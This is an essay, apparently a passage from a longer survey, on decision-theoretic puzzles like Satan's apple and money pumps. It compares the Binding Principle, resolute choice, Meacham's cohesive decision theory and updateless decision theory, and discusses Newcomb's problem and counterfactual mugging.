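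If a refusal ends the trading, this scheme works only on an Eve who doesn't look ahead. If she foresees that she will accept all the later swaps, she should refuse the first. Gustafsson uses this idea to answer infinite money pumps in general. Suppose rationality required you to accept every trade in such a series. At the first trade, you could predict that you would accept all the others and lose money, so you ought to refuse it, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson presents this as a disagreement with Arntzenius and colleagues, and says the proof doesn't assume that you can bind yourself or influence your later choices.

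But in the pump Gustafsson discusses, a refusal ends the series and so settles what happens later, whereas Satan keeps making offers whatever Eve does. If she predicts that she will accept every later token, she will owe the $10 either way, and she should take the 50 cents for token 1. No contradiction follows, so foresight doesn't protect her.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek examine two solutions, binding and a model in which Eve revises her predictions as she deliberates. They conclude that if solutions like these fail, the examples show that money-pump arguments are invalid. Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, so the fact that someone can pump her wouldn't show that they have one.

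The one candidate for a defect in Eve's preferences is their discontinuity at infinity, a kind that Bartha, Barker and Hájek show transfinitely intransitive preferences always have. Eve still satisfies the axiom of expected utility theory called Continuity, which concerns mixing good and bad prospects in varying proportions, because she has a finite utility for every outcome. Banning her kind of discontinuity would mean calling it irrational to care whether one takes finitely or infinitely many pieces, and I can't see a good reason for that apart from the trouble it causes her.

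Even so, the conclusion leaves much of the money-pump argument intact. The dean needs only three trades to guarantee the professor a loss. If we call preferences irrational when they lead to a sure loss over finitely many offers, the professor's preferences are still irrational, but this criterion doesn't show that Eve's are. If nothing else saves her, Eve refutes only the unrestricted claim that people with rational preferences are never open to a sure loss.

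### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues also have a defence that doesn't depend on the number of deals. They say people like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They need this defence because some of their puzzles involve very few bets. Gretel, for example, has a credence of 1/3 that a dart has landed in a certain region of a board. The board is partitioned into cells, and she is about to learn which one the dart hit. Whichever it is, her credence will rise to 2/3. Before learning the cell, she accepts a bet that costs her $3 if the dart is in the region and pays her $2 if it isn't. Afterwards, she accepts a bet that pays $2 if the dart is in the region and costs $3 if it isn't. Each bet has an expected value of a third of a dollar when she accepts it, but together they lose her $1 wherever the dart landed. Credences like hers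 are possible only because the partition has infinitely many cells, but she makes just two choices. If she could bind herself at the start to refuse the second bet, she would no longer be certain to lose money.

This defence rests on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle: if a theory of decision making has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues don't put it in those words, but they confirmed to Meacham that they hold this view. The principle needs a qualification, which Elga supplied. Suppose a rule gives the usual advice to people who can bind themselves but requires everyone else to choose the act with the lowest expected utility. Its absurd advice applies only to people who can't bind themselves, yet nobody would excuse the rule for that reason. Meacham therefore suggests limiting the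 principle to rules that depend only on the agent's present credences, utilities and options.

Meacham rejects the principle even in this form. Binding oneself is an extra option, so an Eve who has it faces a different decision from an Eve who doesn't. The theory does give good results when she can bind herself, but the complaint was about the situation in which she can't.

Meacham draws a comparison with a defence of causal decision theory that few people accept. In a well-known case, a man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, who is very good at predicting him, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. As soon as the man leans towards one city, causal decision theory favours the other. This instability tends to disappear if he can perform a "mixed act", such as letting a coin decide, and if Death can't predict the coin, the man has an even chance of surviving. The defence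 is that bad results never count against a theory if they arise only for agents who lack mixed acts. Meacham finds this implausible. An unpredictable coin would be useful, and so would omniscience, but we can't ignore a theory's bad advice to people who have neither.

Meacham accepts a more modest claim that sounds similar. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then a particular rule isn't at fault for failing to avoid it. This version of "ought implies can" doesn't help causal decision theory here, because some rules, including cohesive decision theory, would keep Eve in the Garden without binding. Arntzenius and colleagues could object that such rules do so by having her refuse a piece she has every reason to take. But that objection assumes causal decision theory's verdict on the single piece, which is part of what is in dispute.

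Meacham also objects that causal decision theory does not recommend itself. If Eve uses the theory, before Satan's first offer, to rank the ways she might choose over the coming hour, taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping scores far higher than choosing as a causal decision theorist would. This ranking might not count against the theory if Eve expected to forget something important, acquire worse values or give in to temptation. But she expects to stay well informed, want the same things and follow the theory perfectly.

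### An awkward consequence for causal decision theorists

If we adopt the Binding Principle, we also have to apply it elsewhere, and Meacham shows that it gives evidential decision theory an advantage. In Newcomb's problem, you may take either the first box alone or both boxes. The second box contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million if a nearly perfect predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. Evidential decision theorists take only the first box and usually become millionaires. Causal decision theorists take both, since the million is already there or not, and usually get $1,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore taunt them by asking "why ain'cha rich?"

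The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied with a version in which both boxes are transparent. Once you can see the contents, even evidential decision theory tells you to take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories tend to get $1,000, and the taunt seems to apply to everyone.

With the Binding Principle, this reply no longer works. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will commit to taking one box before she sees them. The predictor foresees this, and she gets the million. Only those who can't bind themselves end up poor, so by the principle their poverty doesn't count against the theory. Suppose instead that the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. A causal decision theorist knows that nothing she does can affect it, so she has no reason to commit to one box even if she can bind herself. She takes both and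 gets $1,000. Her poor result doesn't depend on an inability to bind herself, so the principle doesn't excuse it.

The principle also defeats a later argument by Arntzenius that evidential decision theorists don't always end up richer than causal ones. A bettor who backs the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they lose. If he backs the Red Sox, he gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they lose. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games, and before every bet an infallible predictor tells him whether he will win it. The causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and backs the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7 over the series. The evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less, and he can expect to lose $7. But if the evidential decision theorist can bind himself before he hears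 the predictions, he will bind himself to backing the Yankees.

None of this proves the Binding Principle false, and an evidential decision theorist might welcome it. But it is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, causal decision theorists who want to use the principle to defend their own theory. They can still say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, but that answer doesn't need the Binding Principle. I think Meacham's main objection succeeds in any case, because a theory must be judged by its advice in the situation the agent is actually in. Meacham counts Eve's ruin as only one demerit of standard decision theory, to be weighed against the alternatives' faults, and allows that some form of the standard theory may still be the best available.

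### What to measure Eve's loss against

In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory without relying on binding. The case against the theory is what Bales calls a pragmatic argument, that it leads its followers into a foreseeable, avoidable loss that nothing makes up for. Eve suffers such a loss compared with other sequences of choices open to her, but she would do so whichever sequence she followed, because another would always have left her better off. If doing worse than some available alternative made a sequence irrational, every sequence would be irrational, and Eve's ruin would not count specifically against causal decision theory.

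Bales contrasts Eve with Jacob, a character in a puzzle by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Jacob is offered one bet after another until he refuses, and if he never refuses, he is certain to lose his stake. If he is sure that he would take all the later bets, causal decision theory tells him to refuse now. If he isn't sure, he doesn't foresee the loss, and it is not very surprising that a rational person can do badly when he doesn't know something important. Eve doesn't have this excuse, because causal decision theory tells her to take the next piece even if she is certain that she will take the rest.

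An obvious reply to Bales is that eating the whole apple leaves Eve worse off than when she began, while eating ten pieces leaves her better off. Gustafsson makes a similar distinction. Anyone faced with endlessly improving options may have to forgo a sure benefit, so forgoing one can't be a sign of irrationality, but paying for what you could have kept for free can be. Bales sees no reason to give the starting point this importance, and suspects that doing so reflects the familiar human tendency to overvalue the status quo. If it is irrational to knowingly end up worse off than you started, it is unclear why it is fine to knowingly end up worse off than you could have been.

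But I don't think the critic needs the status quo. On Meacham's numbers, eating the whole apple leaves Eve 10 units short of the ceiling, while eating only the first ten pieces leaves her about a thousandth of a unit short. The critic can count large shortfalls against a theory, and not tiny ones, without caring where Eve began. Bales has shown that doing worse than some alternative isn't enough to count against a theory. But the critic can still object that Eve's theory leads her to one of the worst available results when she could easily have had one very close to the best.

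One might also deny that the theory ever requires her to take the whole apple. Andrew Bacon, in *A Paradox for Supertask Decision Makers* (2011), argues that rationality may require a certain response at each point in an infinite sequence without requiring it at all of them together, because responding that way at all of them may be impossible. Suppose you must decide whether to press a button at one minute past noon, half a minute past, a quarter of a minute past, and so on, so that there is no first occasion. Each time, you are instructed to press if and only if you have not pressed before. You can obey on any one occasion but not on all of them. If you never press, you disobey every time. If you obey by pressing on some occasion, you had not pressed on any earlier one, though you should have pressed on each of them.

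So even if she must do something at each point, considered separately, it doesn't always follow that she must do it at all of them together. Eve's case is less extreme, since she can take every piece. A causal decision theorist could still say that the theory requires her to take each piece but never requires her to take all of them. That may describe the theory's advice correctly, but if Eve follows that advice at each piece, she will have taken them all by the end of the hour. A rule can keep her in the Garden only if it lets her refuse at least one piece.

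## Rules that choose a whole plan, and updateless decision theory

Some philosophers have proposed rules that allow Eve to refuse a piece because refusing it is part of a good plan. Under such a rule, she might stay in the Garden even though she chooses afresh at every piece and nothing binds her.

### Extra options and resolve

Binding can mean having extra options or having the resolve to carry out a plan. Meacham makes the first sense precise. A decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every decision problem she could face, and binding adds an act that commits her to such a strategy. Binding can also be partial. For example, Eve might have an act that rules out taking any piece after the millionth but leaves her choices about the first million open.

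Resolve alone can't save an Eve who follows standard decision theory, so she needs a different theory if she is to stop by keeping to a plan. Meacham mentions a way to resist the distinction between resolve and extra options. Perhaps someone with an iron will makes only one choice, when she adopts the plan, and that choice leads straight to the outcome. Resolve would then be an extra option, and standard theory would let her use it. The rules below are for an Eve who chooses again each time.

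### Plans that oblige

The philosophers Michael Bratman, Edward McClennen and David Gauthier developed such rules between 1987 and 1994, before Satan's apple appeared. On McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent settles on a plan that looks good at the outset and carries it out, even where another act would look better taken by itself. Gauthier's test is whether completing the plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Bratman emphasizes that intentions should be stable, so a reasonable planner doesn't reopen a settled question without a reason, such as new information.

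Suppose Eve plans to take a million pieces and then stop. When Satan offers the next one, a resolute Eve refuses. If she would have eaten the whole apple without a plan, Gauthier's test also favours stopping, since she keeps the Garden and almost all the apple. On Bratman's view, she has learned nothing that would give her a reason to reconsider. Meacham says such views make stopping obligatory, at least if she planned or committed to it beforehand.

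That condition limits how much the views can help Eve, because she has no plan to keep if she never made one. Even if she did make one, she can see that a plan with one more piece would have been better, and she must not treat this as a reason to switch. Gauthier's test helps here because it compares her plan with having had no plan, not with a slightly better plan.

### Cohesive decision theory

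Meacham's own example of a rule that avoids Eve's ruin is cohesive decision theory, which prescribes the acts she would have bound herself to if she could. It scores each comprehensive strategy by its "cohesive expected utility":

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent follows a particular comprehensive strategy, and the sum runs over the possibilities w. iu(w) is the utility she initially assigned to w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial confidence in w, given in some sense that she follows the strategy. Causal and evidential decision theorists interpret the colon differently, as they do in the ordinary formula for expected utility. The agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy with the highest score.

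The rule gives a definite answer in the case of Gretel, whose two bets on a dart together lose her a dollar. Given her initial credence of 1/3 that the dart is in the region, the first bet is worth about $0.33 and the second about −$1.33. Accepting both is therefore worth −$1, accepting neither $0, and accepting only the first about $0.33. The cohesive rule has her accept only the first bet, even though the second looks good once she learns which cell the dart hit.

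The cohesive rule prescribes an act in each decision problem, as standard theory does, so Gretel doesn't need to have made a plan or to have special willpower. Meacham stresses this difference from Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen. The rule also doesn't require her to ignore what she has learned. A strategy can prescribe taking an umbrella when she believes it is raining and leaving it behind when she believes it is dry. Only the ranking of the strategies depends on her initial outlook.

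The meaning of "initial" is less clear. Meacham prefers the credences a person ought to have if she had no evidence, because the literal reading, the first credences she ever had, seems arbitrary to him. Another possibility is the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Meacham also gives a version for an agent who doesn't know her initial credences. It averages over the candidates, weighting each by how likely she now thinks it is, and uses her current utilities. These choices hardly matter for Eve, because she knows the set-up from the start, and her beliefs about the payoffs and her values stay the same throughout the hour.

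### Permission to stop is not enough

Since Eve has no best strategy, the cohesive rule has to accept any that scores close enough to the ceiling of 1. Suppose again that this means within a thousandth of a unit. Each of the first nine pieces is larger than that, so every acceptable strategy includes them. From piece 10 onwards, if Eve has taken every piece so far, she may take or refuse the next one. (If she skips piece 10, she can still come within the margin by taking pieces 11 to 16.) At piece 500, for example, she may do either, because stopping after 499 pieces and stopping after 500 are both acceptable strategies.

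Meacham notes that the cohesive rule therefore permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. This achieves Meacham's aim of showing that some rule doesn't force Eve into disaster, though it doesn't guarantee that she avoids disaster. If she takes every piece, each of her acts belongs to some acceptable strategy, but no acceptable strategy includes all of them.

To be safe, Eve must settle on one acceptable strategy and keep to it. Meacham's rule doesn't include this requirement, and adding it brings back some of what resolute choice demands. She might not need to remember a plan if she always broke ties the same way, such as by acting on the acceptable strategy with the fewest pieces. With a margin of a thousandth, that strategy is to take the first ten pieces. She would also have to keep the margin fixed, because if she halved it at every piece, she would never stop.

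A tie-breaking rule would also help the infinite line of advisors. Meacham sketches a "global" version of the cohesive rule, in which one grand strategy assigns acts to every possible agent and each agent performs her part. Meacham doesn't apply it to the advisors, but if they all used the same margin and tie-breaking rule, advisor 37 would work out, even from a separate cubicle, that the chosen strategy stops at piece 10 and would advise Eve to refuse piece 37. Without a shared tie-breaking rule, each advisor could recommend taking his piece as part of a different acceptable strategy.

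### Updateless decision theory

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong developed a similar rule. Wei Dai first described what became updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as an algorithm that receives an input, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. The agent works out what would follow from returning each possible output for that input and chooses the one with the best expected results, without first updating its probabilities on the input.

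Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. If you update on this, paying would only lose you $100, so you refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 more on average than refusing, so the updateless agent pays.

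LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the ideal agent as the one with the best policy by its prior beliefs, where a policy is a mapping from observations to actions. Dai's first version didn't quite do this, because it chose an output only for the input it had received. LessWrong illustrates the problem with an agent that sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, the agent chooses $10 if it expects that it would have chosen $10 after the other result. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2024) writes in *UDT1.01*, "Local optimality doesn't imply global optimality here". The revised version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and always takes the $20.

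Eve's case is a more extreme example of how choosing the parts of a plan separately can produce a bad plan. In the coin game, the best choice after heads depends on what the agent would choose after tails. Eve's best answer to each piece is the same whatever her other answers are, but she is ruined if she chooses them separately.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version formally. The score of a mapping f from inputs to outputs is

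EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history of everything the agent cares about, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. This has the same shape as Meacham's formula, with f as the strategy and M as the initial credences. But Meacham allows causal and evidential versions, whereas LessWrong describes updateless theory as closer to the evidential way of thinking about consequences. Dai's agent also counts what follows from its output wherever else the same algorithm runs, including inside a predictor.

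In McAllister's statement, the agent finds the mapping with the highest score before it receives any input, then looks up each response in that mapping. Eve has no highest-scoring mapping, because for any score there is a higher one. An obvious repair is to let her pick a mapping that is good enough. If she picks it once and then looks up her answers, she stays in the Garden. UDT 1.1 would then supply the step that Meacham's rule lacks, since all her answers would come from a single strategy. This repair is an inference from the definitions, and neither Dai nor McAllister discusses Eve.

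Updateless theorists seem to have written little about Eve's problem. LessWrong lists posts on the theory from 2009 to 2026, and none of the titles mentions Satan's apple. The theory's standard problems involve predictors, and its formal models often exclude Eve's difficulty. Diffractor, for example, assumes finitely many observations, actions and steps. This leaves only finitely many ways to assign an action to each possible history, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

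In updateless decision theory, Eve stops because she has chosen a policy and acts on it. Ignoring evidence, which gives the theory its name, doesn't help her. In counterfactual mugging, your earlier and later selves disagree about whether to pay, and the updateless agent sides with the earlier one. Eve's earlier and later selves agree. Before the first offer she already thinks a million and one pieces better than a million, and she still thinks so after taking a million, so going back to her prior beliefs gives her no reason to stop.

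### A game in which new evidence does the harm

One of the other puzzles in the Satan's apple paper, "Two tickets to paradise", does depend on evidence. Two lottery tickets, A and B, are each worth a power of two in dollars ($1, $2, $4 and so on), and one is always worth twice as much as the other. For every whole number n from 0 upwards, the chance that A is worth $2^n and B is worth $2^(n+1) is 1/8 × (3/4)^n. The chance of the reverse is the same.

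Arntzenius and colleagues turn this into a game with two rounds. The values are already fixed, but you haven't seen them. In round 1 you learn what A is worth, and you can pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The organizers then erase your memory of A's value, but not of what you chose. In round 2 you learn what B is worth, and you can pay a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B.

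Suppose A is worth $4. Then B is worth $8 with a chance of 3/7 and $2 with a chance of 4/7, which averages about $4.57. You expect to gain about 56 cents after the one-cent fee, so you pay to switch. In round 2 you learn that B is worth $8. By the same reasoning, A is worth about $9.14 on average, so you pay to switch back. The two switches cancel, and you have lost two cents. The same thing happens whatever the tickets are worth, and you could have broken even by doing nothing.

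This version depends on memory loss, because a player who remembered that A was worth $4 wouldn't pay to swap $8 for it. In another version, nobody forgets anything. Two friends who share their winnings sit in separate rooms, where one learns A's value and the other learns B's. Each has a reason to pay, and together they lose two cents. Arntzenius and colleagues say that even if the friends agree beforehand not to pay, each will pay if he follows causal decision theory and doesn't value keeping agreements for its own sake.

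A rule that ranks policies by prior beliefs excludes the policy of paying in both rounds whatever you learn, because it is certain to do worse than never paying. What the rule recommends is harder to say. For example, it can't compare never paying with the plan of always paying in round 1 and never in round 2, because that plan has no well-defined expected value. If you calculate the plan's expected gain by summing over the possible values of A, every term is positive and the total is infinite. If you sum over the possible values of B instead, nearly every term is negative and the total is minus infinity.

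A player who can bind herself has better options than committing to do nothing in both rounds, as Arntzenius and colleagues recommend, even on their own probabilities. For example, she could commit to paying in round 1 only if A is worth $4 or less, and never in round 2. This plan has a well-defined expected gain of about 28 cents. Raising the limit to $8 increases the expected gain to about 42 cents, and the gain grows without bound as the limit rises. As in Eve's case, there is no best plan, and the player has to settle on one.

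### Refusing a piece that would leave her better off

Under all these rules, Eve refuses a piece even though taking it would make her better off whatever she does later. A critic can ask why a plan, or a ranking she made an hour ago, should outweigh that benefit.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because this guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one, even though people who take one box usually end up far richer. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the agent.

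This reply is stronger in Eve's case than in Newcomb's. A critic can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, but that objection doesn't apply to Eve's case because Satan predicts nothing. If Eve stops after ten pieces, she keeps the Garden because of what she does, although no single refusal is enough to keep it.

In *Coherent Care* (2026), the decision theorist Abram Demski rejects the kind of compromise that says both sides are right because they answer different questions. On that view, taking the piece is the best act and stopping somewhere is a good policy. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't put those decisions in conflict. In one test Demski suggests, a way of deciding fails if some other way would be better from the standpoint of at least one of the agent's decisions and worse from the standpoint of none.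 Eating the whole apple fails, since at every piece Eve would rather end up with nothing than be expelled. But every plan to take finitely many pieces also fails, because at every piece she would rather end up with one more. The test would have to ignore small improvements to distinguish ruin from a negligible shortfall.

Meacham answers a related complaint, that an agent should do what is reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the complaint relies on the theory in dispute. If it means following the cohesive rule, she is already doing what is reasonable. Meacham thinks we should judge the rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This reply is fair but doesn't settle Eve's case, where intuition seems to favour both keeping the Garden and taking the next piece.

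The cohesive rule also recommends some choices that look plainly bad. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking scores higher than staying at home, so the rule recommends going. Eve could face the same danger in the simplified version of the puzzle, where the offers end once she refuses. If she thinks she will probably never stop, she should refuse piece 1. The cohesive rule recommends taking it, because "take ten and stop" is scored on the assumption that she will stop.

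In *Binding and small probabilities*, Pruss (2023) thinks that choosing a strategy and sticking to it is a good way to handle Satan's apple, but worries about how much this can demand. In his example, someone who ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million is offered a deal. With a probability of two in a million, she will have to choose between paying a dollar and rolling a die. If she rolls, she wins a dollar on 1 to 4 and suffers a year of torture on 5 or 6. If the choice never comes, the deal costs her a tiny fraction of a cent. Beforehand, the torture has a probability of less than one in a million, so she ignores it, and her best strategy is to accept the deal and roll. But if the choice comes, she will face a one-in-three chance of torture, and Pruss thinks it would take real brainwashing to make her go through with it. The problem comes largely from her habit of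 ignoring small probabilities. Eve's plan never requires anything so terrible, since after the first million pieces she has to forgo only an invisible amount of apple each time, though she has to do it infinitely often.
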